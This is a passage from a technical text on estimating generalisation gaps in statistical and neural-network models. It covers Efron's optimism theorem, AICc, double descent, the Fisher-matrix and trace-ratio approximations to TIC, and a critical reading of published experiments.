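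For larger networks, estimates may have to be checked against bounds instead. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* derives an upper bound on the local coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and an analytic activation function such as tanh. An estimate clearly above this bound would reveal a fault in the sampling, but an estimate below it could still be wrong.

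The local coefficient gives the excess loss of a Bayesian average near the minimum and, as in the example with variance 4, ignores the spread of the gradients, so even an exact value would not correct a training loss.

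## When parameters are many relative to examples

The derivation of the trace correction holds the number of parameters d fixed while n grows. In practice d may be half of n, or many times n. Linear regression shows what happens in these cases, because its training and test losses have exact formulas. The formulas below use squared error. If the noise variance σ² is known, dividing the squared error by 2σ² converts it to nats per example, up to an additive constant.

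### Efron's theorem

Suppose that each outcome yᵢ is f(xᵢ) plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ², and hold the inputs fixed. Let ŷᵢ be the fitted value for example i from any fitting procedure. The degrees of freedom of the procedure are

df = (1/σ²) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

The covariance measures how closely a fitted value follows the noise in its own outcome. Efron's optimism theorem is

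optimism at the training inputs = (2σ²/n) · df

For the proof, let yᵢ* be a new outcome at the input xᵢ, and expand both squared errors:

E[(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)²] − E[(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²] = 2E[yᵢŷᵢ] − 2E[yᵢ*ŷᵢ]

The expected squares of yᵢ* and yᵢ cancel because the two have the same distribution, and the squares of ŷᵢ cancel because both terms use the same fit. The new outcome is independent of the fit, so E[yᵢ*ŷᵢ] = E[yᵢ]E[ŷᵢ]. The right-hand side is therefore 2Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ), and averaging over the n examples gives the theorem.

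Patil and colleagues point out that the theorem makes no assumptions about the fitting procedure. It doesn't require an invertible Hessian, a completed minimisation or a large sample. For least squares, the covariance is σ² times the leverage of the example. The leverages add up to d, so least squares has exactly d degrees of freedom, even if f is not linear. The correction 2σ²d/n is the one in Mallows' Cp (1973) and corresponds to AIC's d/n.

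A procedure that searches among predictors can have more degrees of freedom than fitted coefficients. Suppose the outcomes are pure noise and an analyst picks the best of 20 uncorrelated predictors, then fits its coefficient by least squares. The fit has one coefficient but about 4.9 degrees of freedom. The LASSO also searches among predictors, but it shrinks the coefficients it keeps. With normal noise the two effects balance, so the LASSO's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero coefficients. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) recount this result in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*.

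### Errors at new inputs

The theorem covers new outcomes at the old inputs. For newly drawn inputs, the optimism also depends on how the inputs vary. Least squares with a correct model has an expected training error of σ²(1 − d/n). Its prediction at a new input x₀ has a variance of σ²x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀, where X is again the matrix of training inputs. If the inputs are normal with mean zero, this averages σ²d/(n − d − 1), so

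optimism at new inputs = σ²(d/n + d/(n − d − 1))

The table gives the values for n = 100 and σ² = 1.

| d | Training advantage, d/n | Shortfall, d/(n − d − 1) | Exact optimism | Classical 2d/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.103 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 1.52 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 1.80 |

The classical formula gives the training advantage exactly, so all of its error is in the shortfall. Because squared error is quadratic in the coefficients, the only approximation in the earlier derivation is replacing the sample Hessian Ĥ with H. With 50 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and 100 examples, there is a direction in which the training inputs have a variance of only about 0.09. The training data only weakly constrain the coefficient in that direction, but new inputs vary as much in that direction as in any other.

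Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, if the noise is independent of the inputs, least squares never does better on average at new inputs than at the training inputs, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The variance is at least as large at new inputs because the average of an inverse matrix is at least as large as the inverse of the average. The rule doesn't hold for every method, since heavily penalised ridge regression has less variance at new inputs than at the training inputs.

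Whether the inputs are normally distributed matters little when n and d are both large. Patil and colleagues give the same limit for any inputs that are linear mixtures of independent components with slightly more than four finite moments. A wrong model matters more, because any part of f that no linear function of the inputs can capture acts like additional noise at new inputs. Suppose d is half of n, and the noise and the missed part both have variance 1. The optimism at new inputs is then about 3, compared with 1.5 if the model missed nothing, while Efron's theorem still gives 1 at the training inputs.

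### AICc

AIC is usually applied to regressions whose noise variance is also unknown, which adds a second error. Sugiura derived a correction for this error in 1978, and Hurvich and Tsai developed the correction further in 1989 under the name AICc.

Suppose a correct model has k coefficients and normal noise, so that d = k + 1 with the variance included. The fitted variance σ̂² is the average squared residual. Apart from the term ½ log(2πσ̂²), which is the same for old and new outcomes, the training loss is exactly ½. The loss on new outcomes at the training inputs is their average squared error divided by 2σ̂². Two facts about normal regression give its expectation:

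- the squared error on new outcomes averages σ²(1 + k/n) and is independent of σ̂²;
- σ²/σ̂² averages n/(n − k − 2), because nσ̂²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − k degrees of freedom.

Multiplying the two, halving the product and subtracting ½ gives

optimism = (k + 1)/(n − k − 2) = d/(n − d − 1)

AICc uses this correction in place of AIC's d/n. When k = 1 (a constant mean), n times the correction is 2n/(n − 3), the value found earlier for the normal model. Burnham and Anderson recommend AICc when there are fewer than about 40 examples per parameter.

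AICc corrects the error that comes from fitting the variance, but its derivation keeps the inputs fixed, so it leaves out the extra error at new inputs. If the inputs are normally distributed, the same calculation with the error at new inputs gives the last column of this table, again for n = 100 and in nats per example.

| Coefficients | AIC | AICc, exact at the training inputs | Exact at new inputs |
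|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 1.06 | 1.60 |
| 90 | 0.91 | 11.4 | 68.3 |

With 50 coefficients, AICc removes about half of AIC's error. For models other than normal linear regression, d/(n − d − 1) is only a rule of thumb.

### Rescaling the training error

For squared error at new inputs, Rosset and Tibshirani extend Mallows' Cp to a criterion that they call RCp, which applies when the inputs are normal and the linear model is correct. If σ² is unknown, an analyst can replace it with the usual unbiased estimate, the sum of squared residuals divided by n − d. The exact optimism formula then becomes a multiplication:

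estimated test error = training error · n(n − 1)/((n − d)(n − d − 1))

This nearly equals generalised cross-validation, a method from the 1970s that divides the training error by (1 − df/n)². It is the leave-one-out formula with each leverage replaced by the average leverage. For 50 coefficients and 100 examples, the expected training error is 0.5 and the test error is 2.02. Generalised cross-validation averages 2.00, while adding 2d/n gives 1.50. For 90 coefficients, the test error is 11.0, generalised cross-validation averages 10.0, and adding 2d/n gives 1.9.

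The rescaling also works with penalties. Patil and colleagues cite proofs that it is exact, in the limit of large n with a constant ratio of d to n, for ridge regression and for least squares with other convex penalties. In those cases df is the quantity in Efron's theorem, so the classical degrees of freedom can still be used to estimate error on new inputs, even though the classical additive correction fails.

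### Exact fits and double descent

Once d reaches n, a linear model can usually fit every outcome exactly. Each fitted value then equals its outcome, so Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ) = σ² and the degrees of freedom are n. This holds for any exact fit, whatever its test loss. Efron's theorem still holds, and the optimism at the training inputs is 2σ². But every exact fit has zero training error, so the theorem gives the same error for all of them and can't be used to rank them.

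The plug-in trace does no better, because the estimated correction is zero. All residuals are zero, so the gradients are zero and Ĉ is the zero matrix. Ĥ also has no inverse when d exceeds n.

Among the many coefficient vectors that fit exactly, the usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. The table shows its expected errors for n = 100 when the outcomes are pure noise with variance 1 and the inputs are normal and uncorrelated, with equal variances.

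| d | Training error | Error at new inputs | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 90 |
| 110 | 0 | 12.1 | 100 |
| 200 | 0 | 2.01 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1.11 | 100 |

The error at new inputs rises to a peak around d = n, where its expectation is infinite, and then falls. In problems with a real signal, the error often falls before the rise too, as added features capture more of the signal. This pattern is called double descent. Near the peak, some combinations of outcomes can be matched only with enormous coefficients. With many more parameters, there are more ways to fit the same outcomes, and the solution with the smallest norm spreads the noise thinly over many directions. AIC with a known variance adds d/n to the training loss, so it ranks the model with 110 parameters above the one with 1,000, although the larger model predicts far better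 here.

A small solution also shrinks the signal. According to *The φ Curve* (2025), when n and d are large the squared length of the fitted coefficient vector is about

‖β‖²n/d + σ²n/(d − n)

where β contains the true coefficients. The test error is lowest when this squared length equals ‖β‖² − σ², provided that the difference is positive. Suppose ‖β‖² is 4, σ² is 1 and the inputs have variance 1. With d = 1.1n, the squared length is 13.6 and the test error exceeds the noise by 10.4. With d = 2n the values are 3 and 3, and with d = 10n they are 0.5 and 3.7. Always predicting zero would give an excess of 4, so at 10n the model has lost most of the signal.

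In *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, Luo and Zhu (2025) describe the same peak in terms of optimism and derive large-sample formulas for linear and kernel ridge regression. In their experiments, ReLU networks behaved differently from the kernel models, so results for linear models may not carry over to networks.

*Flatness After All?* (2025) concludes that it is impossible to estimate the generalisation gap under overfitting. The paper considers estimates quite robust where Tr(C)/Tr(H) is close to 1, whereas an exact squared-error fit gives a ratio of 0 on the training examples. For linear models the conclusion is too strong. As a ridge penalty goes to zero, the residual and one minus the leverage vanish at the same rate, so their ratio, the leave-one-out error, tends to

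(K⁻¹y)ᵢ/(K⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where K = XXᵀ

For the table's 200-parameter model, the squares of these ratios average 1.99, compared with a test error of 2.01. The data still contain information about test error that is no longer in the training gradients.

Another approach compares exact fits without estimating their test loss. Hodgkinson and colleagues proposed the interpolating information criterion in 2023 for models with zero training error. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) motivates the marginal likelihood, whose negative logarithm is the free energy described earlier, as a measure of a model's quality. For a noiseless linear model whose coefficients have independent normal priors with variance τ, the free energy is

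‖β̂‖²/(2τ) + ½ log det(XXᵀ) + (n/2) log(2πτ)

where β̂ is the smallest exact solution. The first term favours small coefficients and the second favours low curvature. Like BIC, the result rates how well the model and prior predicted the observed outcomes, so an analyst can't read it as a corrected training loss.

### Degrees of freedom at new inputs

Patil and colleagues propose a measure of complexity that does distinguish between exact fits. They take least squares with normal inputs and a correct model as a reference, and ask how many parameters it would need to have the same optimism at new inputs as the model in question. If that optimism divided by σ² is x, the random-input degrees of freedom are the solution d of

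x = d/n + d/(n − d − 1)

The solution lies between 0 and n − 1. For large n, it is about n(1 + x/2 − √(1 + x²/4)). In the pure-noise example, the models with 110, 200 and 1,000 parameters have 91, 58 and 41 random-input degrees of freedom, respectively, but each has 100 under Efron's definition.

The measure has two versions. The "emergent" version uses the real outcomes, so it includes errors from a model that misses part of the signal. The "intrinsic" version refits the model to pure noise and measures only its tendency to overfit. For ridge regression and the smallest exact solution, the emergent value is never below the intrinsic one.

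In their main example, Patil and colleagues fit least squares to 100 examples with between 1 and 300 features and average over 500 simulated datasets. The true function is partly nonlinear, and the features with the largest linear effects enter first. The test error shows double descent, and the best model has more features than examples. Efron's degrees of freedom rise to 100 and stay there. The intrinsic degrees of freedom fall again beyond 100 features, and by this measure the best model has fairly low complexity. They found a similar pattern in random forests with 2,000 examples. Once a single tree fits the data exactly, adding more trees lowers the random-input degrees of freedom, while Efron's stay constant.

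The intrinsic value can't fall to zero for an exact fit. A proof in the paper gives zero as the limit as d/n grows, but the paper's formula implies a floor of about 0.38n. A model that fits pure noise exactly has a training error of zero and a test error of at least σ², so x is at least 1.

Random-input degrees of freedom also can't replace a test set, because computing them requires an estimate of the test error. Patil and colleagues suggest using cross-validation for that estimate, and the error of the best available model in place of the noise variance. The measure thus describes how complex a fitted model is, once someone has measured the model's generalisation gap by other means.

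### Functional variance with a fixed penalty

A penalty prevents an exact fit, so the training residuals are still informative. Okuno and Yano (2021), in *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, study ridge regression with at least as many parameters as examples. They treat the penalty as a normal prior and ask whether the functional variance V, the correction in WAIC, matches the gap between training and test log loss.

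The gap in their theorem is for one coefficient vector drawn from the posterior, with new outcomes at the training inputs. Its total over the n examples is exactly Σhᵢ, the effective number of parameters of ridge regression, where hᵢ is the leverage of example i with the penalty included. Under the posterior, the prediction for example i is normal with variance σ²hᵢ. If rᵢ is the residual of the ridge fit, a short calculation gives

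V = Σ (rᵢ²hᵢ/σ² + hᵢ²/2)

When every leverage is small, the squared residuals average about σ² and V is close to Σhᵢ.

The theorem's conditions keep the leverages small. The penalty α is a fixed positive number, the inputs are normal, and their total variance stays bounded as n and d grow. These conditions keep Σhᵢ below roughly the total variance divided by α. With a total variance of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, for example, the model has at most about 10 effective parameters, however many coefficients it has. The true coefficients must also be small enough to keep the signal bounded, and the likelihood must use the true noise variance, though the noise need not be normal. The expected value of V then differs from the total gap by at most about 1/√n, up to a slowly growing factor, and this rate does not depend on d.

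The theorem allows any number of parameters, but their effective number must stay bounded. It doesn't extend to exact fits. If the penalty goes to zero with d ≥ n, every leverage becomes 1 and every residual becomes 0. V is then n/2, which is half the true total gap at the training inputs.

Okuno and Yano tested the theory on simulated data with 1.5 times as many parameters as examples and a penalty of 0.1. They computed V from exact posterior samples and from a Langevin approximation. The approximation is a full-batch version of the SGLD sampler described earlier and needs no d × d matrix. They also tried TIC, inverting the Hessian only over its nonzero eigenvalues. The table gives total corrections, averaged over 50 datasets; dividing by n gives the corrections per example.

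| Variance of the inputs in direction i | n | True gap | V | Langevin V | TIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in ten directions, otherwise 0 | 400 | 9.09 | 8.78 | 8.95 | 9.54 |
| 1/i² | 800 | 4.46 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 788 |
| 1/i | 800 | 43.5 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 721 |

In the last row, the total variance grows with n, so the theorem does not apply, and V is about 7 per cent too low. At n = 200 it is 18 per cent too low.

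TIC fails because it combines gradients from a penalised fit with the curvature of the unpenalised loss. Directions in which the inputs hardly vary then count almost fully, although the penalty prevents the fit from using them. Okuno and Yano report that Shibata's RIC, which includes the penalty in the curvature, behaves much like V in these experiments. The trace formula itself is therefore adequate here, but RIC requires inverting a d × d matrix. In a timing test with 100 examples and 2,000 parameters, the exact version of V took 19 seconds and the Langevin version took 5.

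The theorem covers only linear models, so the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. Okuno and Yano trained networks with one hidden layer and 350 to 2,550 parameters on simulated data. With 50 examples, the Langevin estimate was only 31 to 65 per cent of the true gap. With 1,000 examples, it was 80 to 106 per cent for the networks with more parameters than examples. Training started from the true parameters plus random noise, which made the conditions easy in one respect. It also ran for only 0.3n steps, or 15 steps on the smallest datasets, so those networks were probably far from a minimum.

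The same paper also uses seven real regression datasets, with 208 to 949 examples each, and networks with 700 to 1,800 parameters. Across the datasets, training loss plus the Langevin estimate had a rank correlation of 0.75 with ten-fold cross-validation loss, while training loss alone had a correlation of −0.75. Seven datasets are few, and the benchmark is doubtful because each cross-validation run started from a network already trained on the whole dataset, including the examples that the run left out. This may have made the cross-validation losses too low, which would help explain why the corrected training loss was higher than the cross-validation loss in six of the seven datasets.

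## Computing and testing the correction in neural networks

The Langevin estimate avoids the matrices in the trace term. Calculating the trace itself means dealing with their size, because H has one row and one column for every parameter. Naganuma and colleagues estimate that an exact calculation for ResNet-8, a small image-recognition network, needs about 200 terabytes of memory. Their version has about 4.9 million parameters, so H has 24 trillion entries, which fill 193 terabytes at eight bytes each. For VGG-16, a larger image network with 134 million parameters, H alone would fill about 144,000 terabytes.

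Researchers have therefore either studied very small networks or approximated the trace. Some approximations change the trace term by a factor of thousands or more, which affects how the experiments should be interpreted.

### The Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian

Second derivatives are expensive to compute in a network, so a common first step is to replace H with the Fisher matrix F, which needs only gradients. Let z be the vector of the network's outputs, with one score for each class, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of z with respect to the parameters. By the chain rule, the second derivatives of the loss on one example are

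∇²ℓ = JᵀAJ + Σ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ

where A contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. With the usual log loss for classification, A depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the true class. The average of the first term is then exactly F, and H differs from F only by the average of the second term. That average is zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters, or if the predicted probabilities are correct for every input.

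Naganuma and colleagues state that H and F are exactly equal for networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. The reason they give, that the activations have no second derivative, covers only pairs of weights in the same layer. In the smallest two-layer network, f(x) = abx, the second derivative with respect to a alone is zero, but the mixed derivative with respect to a and b is x. So H and F agree in the blocks that belong to single layers and can differ in the blocks that link layers. Their traces and diagonals agree, but their inverses need not. (Kinks can also add curvature to the expected loss that an average of second derivatives misses, as in the Laplace model.)

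In practice the difference seems to matter little. Thomas and colleagues compared the matrices while training several hundred small networks. H and F had nearly the same trace, and after an early phase they also pointed in nearly the same directions. C was roughly proportional to both but larger. Using F instead of H barely changed how well the trace term predicted the generalisation gap.

Computing F exactly still requires one gradient for every class and example. Naganuma and colleagues instead draw a single label for each example from the network's predicted probabilities, which gives the correct value on average with one gradient per example. In their timing test on a small two-layer network, computing the exact trace took 105 seconds with H and 11 seconds with F.

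### Directions with almost no curvature

F has no negative eigenvalues, but in a neural network most of its eigenvalues, like those of H, are close to zero. F's inverse is then enormous or does not exist. Thomas and colleagues drop every eigenvalue of H below a thousandth of the largest and invert H only in the remaining directions. They report that a lower cut-off sometimes made the estimate very noisy, while a higher one led to severe underestimation.

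The estimate can depend heavily on the cut-off. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and C is twice H, so each direction kept adds 2 to the trace term. A cut-off at a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue keeps 10 directions and gives a trace term of 20. Lowering the cut-off to a thousandth keeps 31 directions and gives 62, and lowering it to a ten-thousandth keeps 100 and gives 200.

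Real spectra have more structure than this. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, describes a pattern that appears in many trained classifiers. With ten classes, the spectrum has one very large eigenvalue, nine smaller ones, about 90 smaller still, and a continuous bulk near zero. Papyan attributes the largest eigenvalue to the overall average of the gradients, the next nine to differences between the class averages, the group of about 90 to differences between the averages for each pairing of a true class with a possible label, and the bulk to variation among examples with the same pairing. A cut-off above the bulk therefore leaves at most about a hundred directions, whatever the size of the network, while a cut-off inside the bulk can leave many thousands.

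Whether a flat direction should count towards the correction depends on the training run. If the predictions do not change in that direction, it contributes nothing to the optimism. If they change slightly, training to convergence would still fit noise there, but a real run may stop before that happens. In linear regression, after k steps of gradient descent with step size ε, the parameters have moved only a small fraction of the way to the minimum in directions with curvature well below 1/(εk). This is a reason to set the cut-off near 1/(εk) rather than at a fixed fraction of the largest eigenvalue, which has no such justification.

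Damping, a smoother remedy, adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue of H before the inversion, so a direction with curvature h and gradient variance c contributes c/(h + λ) instead of c/h. Weight decay gives the same formula. If the network was trained with weight decay of strength λ, damping by λ adds the curvature of the penalty, and the result is the trace in NIC and RIC. Damping by any other amount still stabilizes the calculation, but it corresponds to a penalty that training did not use.

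### Blocks and diagonals

A block-diagonal approximation keeps each matrix's entries for pairs of parameters in the same layer and sets the rest to zero. The largest matrix to invert then has one row for each parameter in the largest layer. Naganuma and colleagues justify this with earlier work on very wide networks, in which the entries that link different layers are small compared with those within layers.

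The diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal entries of each matrix, so the trace term becomes the sum of Cⱼⱼ/Hⱼⱼ and requires no matrix inversion. Ward's stabilised trace for mortgage models was a diagonal approximation of this kind.

The diagonal version can be too large or too small. It is too large for a correct linear model that receives the same input twice. The model's predictions depend only on the sum of the two coefficients, so it has one effective parameter, but the diagonal version gives 2. It is too small when two parameters each have a curvature of 1 and a gradient variance of 1, their gradients are uncorrelated, and the off-diagonal entry of H is 0.9. The diagonal version again gives 2, but the full trace is 10.5, because the loss has a curvature of only 0.1 when one parameter rises and the other falls by the same amount.

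Overcounting is the greater risk in large networks, because many parameters have overlapping effects. The diagonal sum counts each parameter in full, even if the data can distinguish only a few combinations of them.

### Traces from random vectors

The traces of C and H are much easier to compute than the trace of H⁻¹C. Tr(C) is the average squared length of the gradient. Hutchinson's method estimates Tr(H) by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. On average, vᵀHv equals Tr(H) because every off-diagonal entry of H is multiplied by 1 as often as by −1. For example, if H has diagonal entries 2 and 3 and an off-diagonal entry of 1, then vᵀHv is 7 when the two entries of v have the same sign and 3 when they differ, so its average is 5, the trace of H.

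Computing Hv takes about as much computation as a few gradients and doesn't require storing H. The same method also estimates the diagonal of H, since multiplying each entry of Hv by the matching entry of v gives the diagonal on average. It could also estimate Tr(H⁻¹C), but each random vector would require solving a system of d equations, which is difficult when H is nearly singular.

### The ratio of the traces

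Thomas and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute, the ratio Tr(C)/Tr(F), and Naganuma and colleagues rely on it for most of their results. When H is invertible with positive eigenvalues and F equals H, the ratio is a lower bound on the trace term:

Tr(H⁻¹C) ≥ Tr(C)/(largest eigenvalue of H) ≥ Tr(C)/Tr(H)

The first step holds because the smallest eigenvalue of H⁻¹ is one over the largest eigenvalue of H. The second holds because the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Naganuma and colleagues state the bound for the diagonal version, and the same argument applies to it.

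The bound is usually very loose. The ratio can be written as a weighted average,

Tr(C)/Tr(H) = Σ wⱼ · Cⱼⱼ/Hⱼⱼ, with wⱼ = Hⱼⱼ/Tr(H)

whereas the diagonal version adds up the same fractions without weights. For a correct model every fraction is 1, so the ratio is 1 whether the model has ten parameters or ten million. The ratio thus omits exactly the part of the correction that AIC counts.

Thomas and colleagues explain the ratio's success by noting that C is roughly proportional to F. If C = αF, then Tr(C) is α times Tr(F), so the ratio is α, not dα as they write. The table gives each version's value in this case, for a matrix F with k nonzero eigenvalues and no zeros on its diagonal.

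| Version | Value if C = αF | Largest matrix to invert |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, zero eigenvalues dropped | kα | d × d |
| Diagonal | dα | none |
| Ratio of traces | α | none |

For ResNet-8 with ten classes and 40,000 training images, k is at most 360,000. Each image adds at most nine independent directions, because adding the same number to all ten scores doesn't change the probabilities. With α = 1 and n = 40,000, the full trace gives a correction of up to 9 nats per example, the diagonal version gives 123 nats, and the ratio divided by n gives 0.000025 nats. For comparison, guessing all ten classes with equal probability gives a loss of only 2.3 nats.

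The ratio also depends on the units of the parameters, while the full trace and its diagonal version do not. Suppose two parameters each have a curvature of 1, with gradient variances of 1 and 3. The trace term is 4 and the ratio is 2. If a change of units makes the second parameter's value ten times larger, its curvature falls to 0.01 and its gradient variance to 0.03. The trace term is still 4, but the ratio falls to 1.02. In a ReLU network, the ratio can change even if the units stay the same, because multiplying all the weights of one layer by ten and dividing those of the next by ten changes the ratio without changing any prediction.

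These weaknesses matter less when comparing training runs of one network, where the number of directions and the scale of the weights may be similar. *COCKPIT* (Schneider, Dangel and Hennig, 2021), a tool for monitoring network training, plots a diagonal version of the trace alongside other measurements, computing it from the few examples in the current training step. An engineer can watch how the trace changes over time without needing its absolute value.

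### Tests on small networks

Thomas and colleagues ran what they believed to be the first experimental test of TIC on deep networks. They reduced images to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels, which kept the networks small enough for the matrices to be computed exactly but still able to fit random labels.

Their first experiment used 2,000 pictures of house numbers and networks with one hidden layer. In one series the layer had between 8 and 100 units. In the other it had 70 units, and they replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of the labels with random ones. They compared the gap with three estimates: TIC, AIC and the sensitivity, which measures how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the input. TIC followed the gap most closely in both series.

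The series with random labels is a hard test for AIC. A network with 70 hidden units has about 4,200 parameters, so AIC predicts a gap of about 2.1 nats regardless of the labels. The real gap grows as the labels become more random, because the network memorises labels that do not help with new images. Unlike the parameter count, the spread of the gradients can reflect this growth.

The second experiment tested 450 combinations of five architectures (logistic regression, networks with one and two hidden layers, and two small convolutional networks), three image datasets, three learning rates, two batch sizes and five training-set sizes from 5,000 to 50,000. Each combination was measured at ten points during training. Across all of them, TIC was close to the gap, whereas the trace of H alone was much more weakly related to it. This supports the argument that curvature alone cannot determine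 the gap. The ratio of traces worked best for large gaps and tended to overestimate small ones.

### Tests on larger networks

Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models in 15 settings, each pairing one of 12 architectures with one of four datasets. Within each setting, a search algorithm varied the learning rate, momentum and similar choices. They then tested whether models with a larger trace estimate also had a larger gap. The table gives the correlations between the ratio of traces and the gap for ten of the settings. TinyMNIST consists of shrunken pictures of handwritten digits. A skip connection carries a layer's input past that layer.

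| Data and network | d/n | Pearson correlation | Kendall rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMNIST, 2 layers | 0.09 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| TinyMNIST, 3 layers | 0.02 | −0.77 | −0.44 |
| TinyMNIST, 3 layers, skip connections | 0.02 | −0.35 | −0.14 |
| TinyMNIST, 3 linear layers | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| TinyMNIST, 3 linear layers, skip connections | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
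| MNIST, simple convolutional network | 269 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 3,358 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-8 | 123 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-8 | 123 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The correlations are highest for networks with over a hundred parameters per example, where the second-order expansion has no justification, and negative for the nonlinear networks with 11 to 50 examples per parameter. This is the reverse of what classical theory would suggest, since the expansion should be most accurate with many examples per parameter.

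The approximation is not the main reason for the failure in small networks. On TinyMNIST, the study also computed the full trace, using F in place of H. The table shows its Pearson correlation with the gap alongside those of the shortcuts.

| Network on TinyMNIST | Full trace | Block-diagonal | Diagonal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| 3 layers | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.42 | −0.77 |
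| 3 layers, skip connections | −0.33 | −0.08 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| 3 linear layers | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| 3 linear layers, skip connections | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

For the three-layer network, even the full trace has a correlation of −0.68. For the two-layer network, using the diagonal version or the ratio changes the sign of the correlation, so these shortcuts are not always safe replacements for the full trace.

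The gaps may have been too small to predict. With 0.02 parameters per example, a correct model has an optimism of only about 0.02 nats. The study also took the absolute value of the gap, so a test loss slightly below the training loss counts as a positive gap. Unfinished training may also have contributed. The three-layer networks trained for only 300 steps, with learning rates as low as 0.0001, and a network whose parameters have barely changed from their initial values has almost no gap, whatever its trace.

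Two further experiments used the same digits but varied d/n. For the three-layer linear network, using only 5 per cent of the data raised the correlation from 0.26 to 0.81. Widening the three-layer network with skip connections until it had 14 parameters per example raised the correlation from −0.35 to 0.97. Naganuma and colleagues read this as evidence that the criterion works near the regime of very wide networks. But having fewer data or more parameters also increases overfitting, which makes the gaps larger and easier to predict.

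### Gradients on held-out data

Thomas and colleagues computed H and C on test images, and Naganuma and colleagues estimated the trace on validation images. Both studies therefore used labels from outside the training set.

This suggests a simpler explanation of the high correlations. The gradient of the log loss is large when a network is confident and wrong. Held-out gradients thus contain direct information about held-out errors. Suppose a classifier with two classes fits all its training images and always gives a probability of 0.99 to the class it chooses. On an image that it classifies correctly, the squared gradient with respect to its output score is 0.0001, and on an error it is 0.98. The curvature is 0.0099 in both cases. If the weights affect the score about equally strongly for all images, the ratio of traces depends only on how many held-out images the classifier gets wrong:

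| Held-out images classified wrongly | Generalisation gap (nats) | Tr(C)/Tr(F), held-out images | Tr(C)/Tr(F), training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.046 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.46 | 9.9 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 19.8 | 0.01 |

The held-out ratio is almost exactly proportional to the gap, even though this calculation uses no best parameter, second-order expansion or assumption about n. The ratio on the training images is the same in all three cases, so it provides no information about the gap. This is a mild form of the vanishing gradients described for exact fits.

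Naganuma and colleagues found no correlation between the gap and Tr(C), Tr(F) or Tr(H) alone. This also fits the simpler explanation. The length of a gradient depends on the error in the predicted probability and on how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. The second factor varies between training runs, and dividing by Tr(F) removes most of it.

Anyone with labelled held-out images can also use them to compute the held-out loss, a direct, unbiased estimate of the test loss. The experiments are therefore better evidence about what the gap is related to than about how to avoid needing held-out data.

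A high correlation also doesn't mean that the estimate has the right size. An estimate that is always a hundred times too large has a correlation of 1 with the gap. It can rank models by their gaps, but if it were added to the training loss, it would dominate the sum. The relative size of the two terms matters in practice, because the TIC formula that Naganuma and colleagues print adds the trace to the average loss without dividing the trace by n.

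They tried the criterion on one practical task, choosing training settings for ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10 by successive halving. This method trains many candidates briefly, drops those with the worst scores and continues training the rest. The search kept the candidate that would eventually be best when it used TIC as the intermediate score, and the one that would be third best when it used the validation loss. This was a single search in a single setting, so chance could easily explain the difference.

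Naganuma and colleagues argue that TIC should be the better score because it is equivalent to leave-one-out cross-validation, which they say has an error of order 1/n, compared with 1/√n for a held-out set. But these orders describe different quantities, since for fixed d, 1/n is the size of the average error that the correction removes, while the corrected loss from one training set still varies by order 1/√n.

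### The argument from very wide networks

Neural networks are singular models, so the usual derivation does not cover them. Naganuma and colleagues argue that the derivation becomes valid again near the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime a network is so wide that training hardly changes any single weight, and its output stays close to a linear approximation around the initial parameters θ₀:

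f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀)

Training then works like linear regression with the gradients ∇f(x, θ₀) as the inputs. The kernel K is the n × n matrix of inner products between these gradients for all pairs of training examples, and it stays nearly constant during training.

The proof needs an invertible Fisher matrix, a unique minimum and a fitted parameter with a normal distribution. To justify invertibility, Naganuma and colleagues cite a theorem that K has only positive eigenvalues and add that F and K have the same eigenvalues, but the two matrices share only the nonzero ones. With a single training example and the gradient (1, 1), K is 2, while the corresponding 2 × 2 matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 0 and so has no inverse. The sample Fisher matrix must be singular whenever there are more parameters than the examples can distinguish, even if all of K's eigenvalues are positive.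 For ResNet-8, at least 93 per cent of the sample Fisher matrix's eigenvalues are zero.

The minimum is also not unique, because changing θ in a direction with a zero eigenvalue leaves every training prediction the same. Gradient descent reaches a minimum that depends on its starting point, θ₀. With squared error and enough training, this minimum is the exact fit closest to θ₀, and the trace correction fails for such fits.

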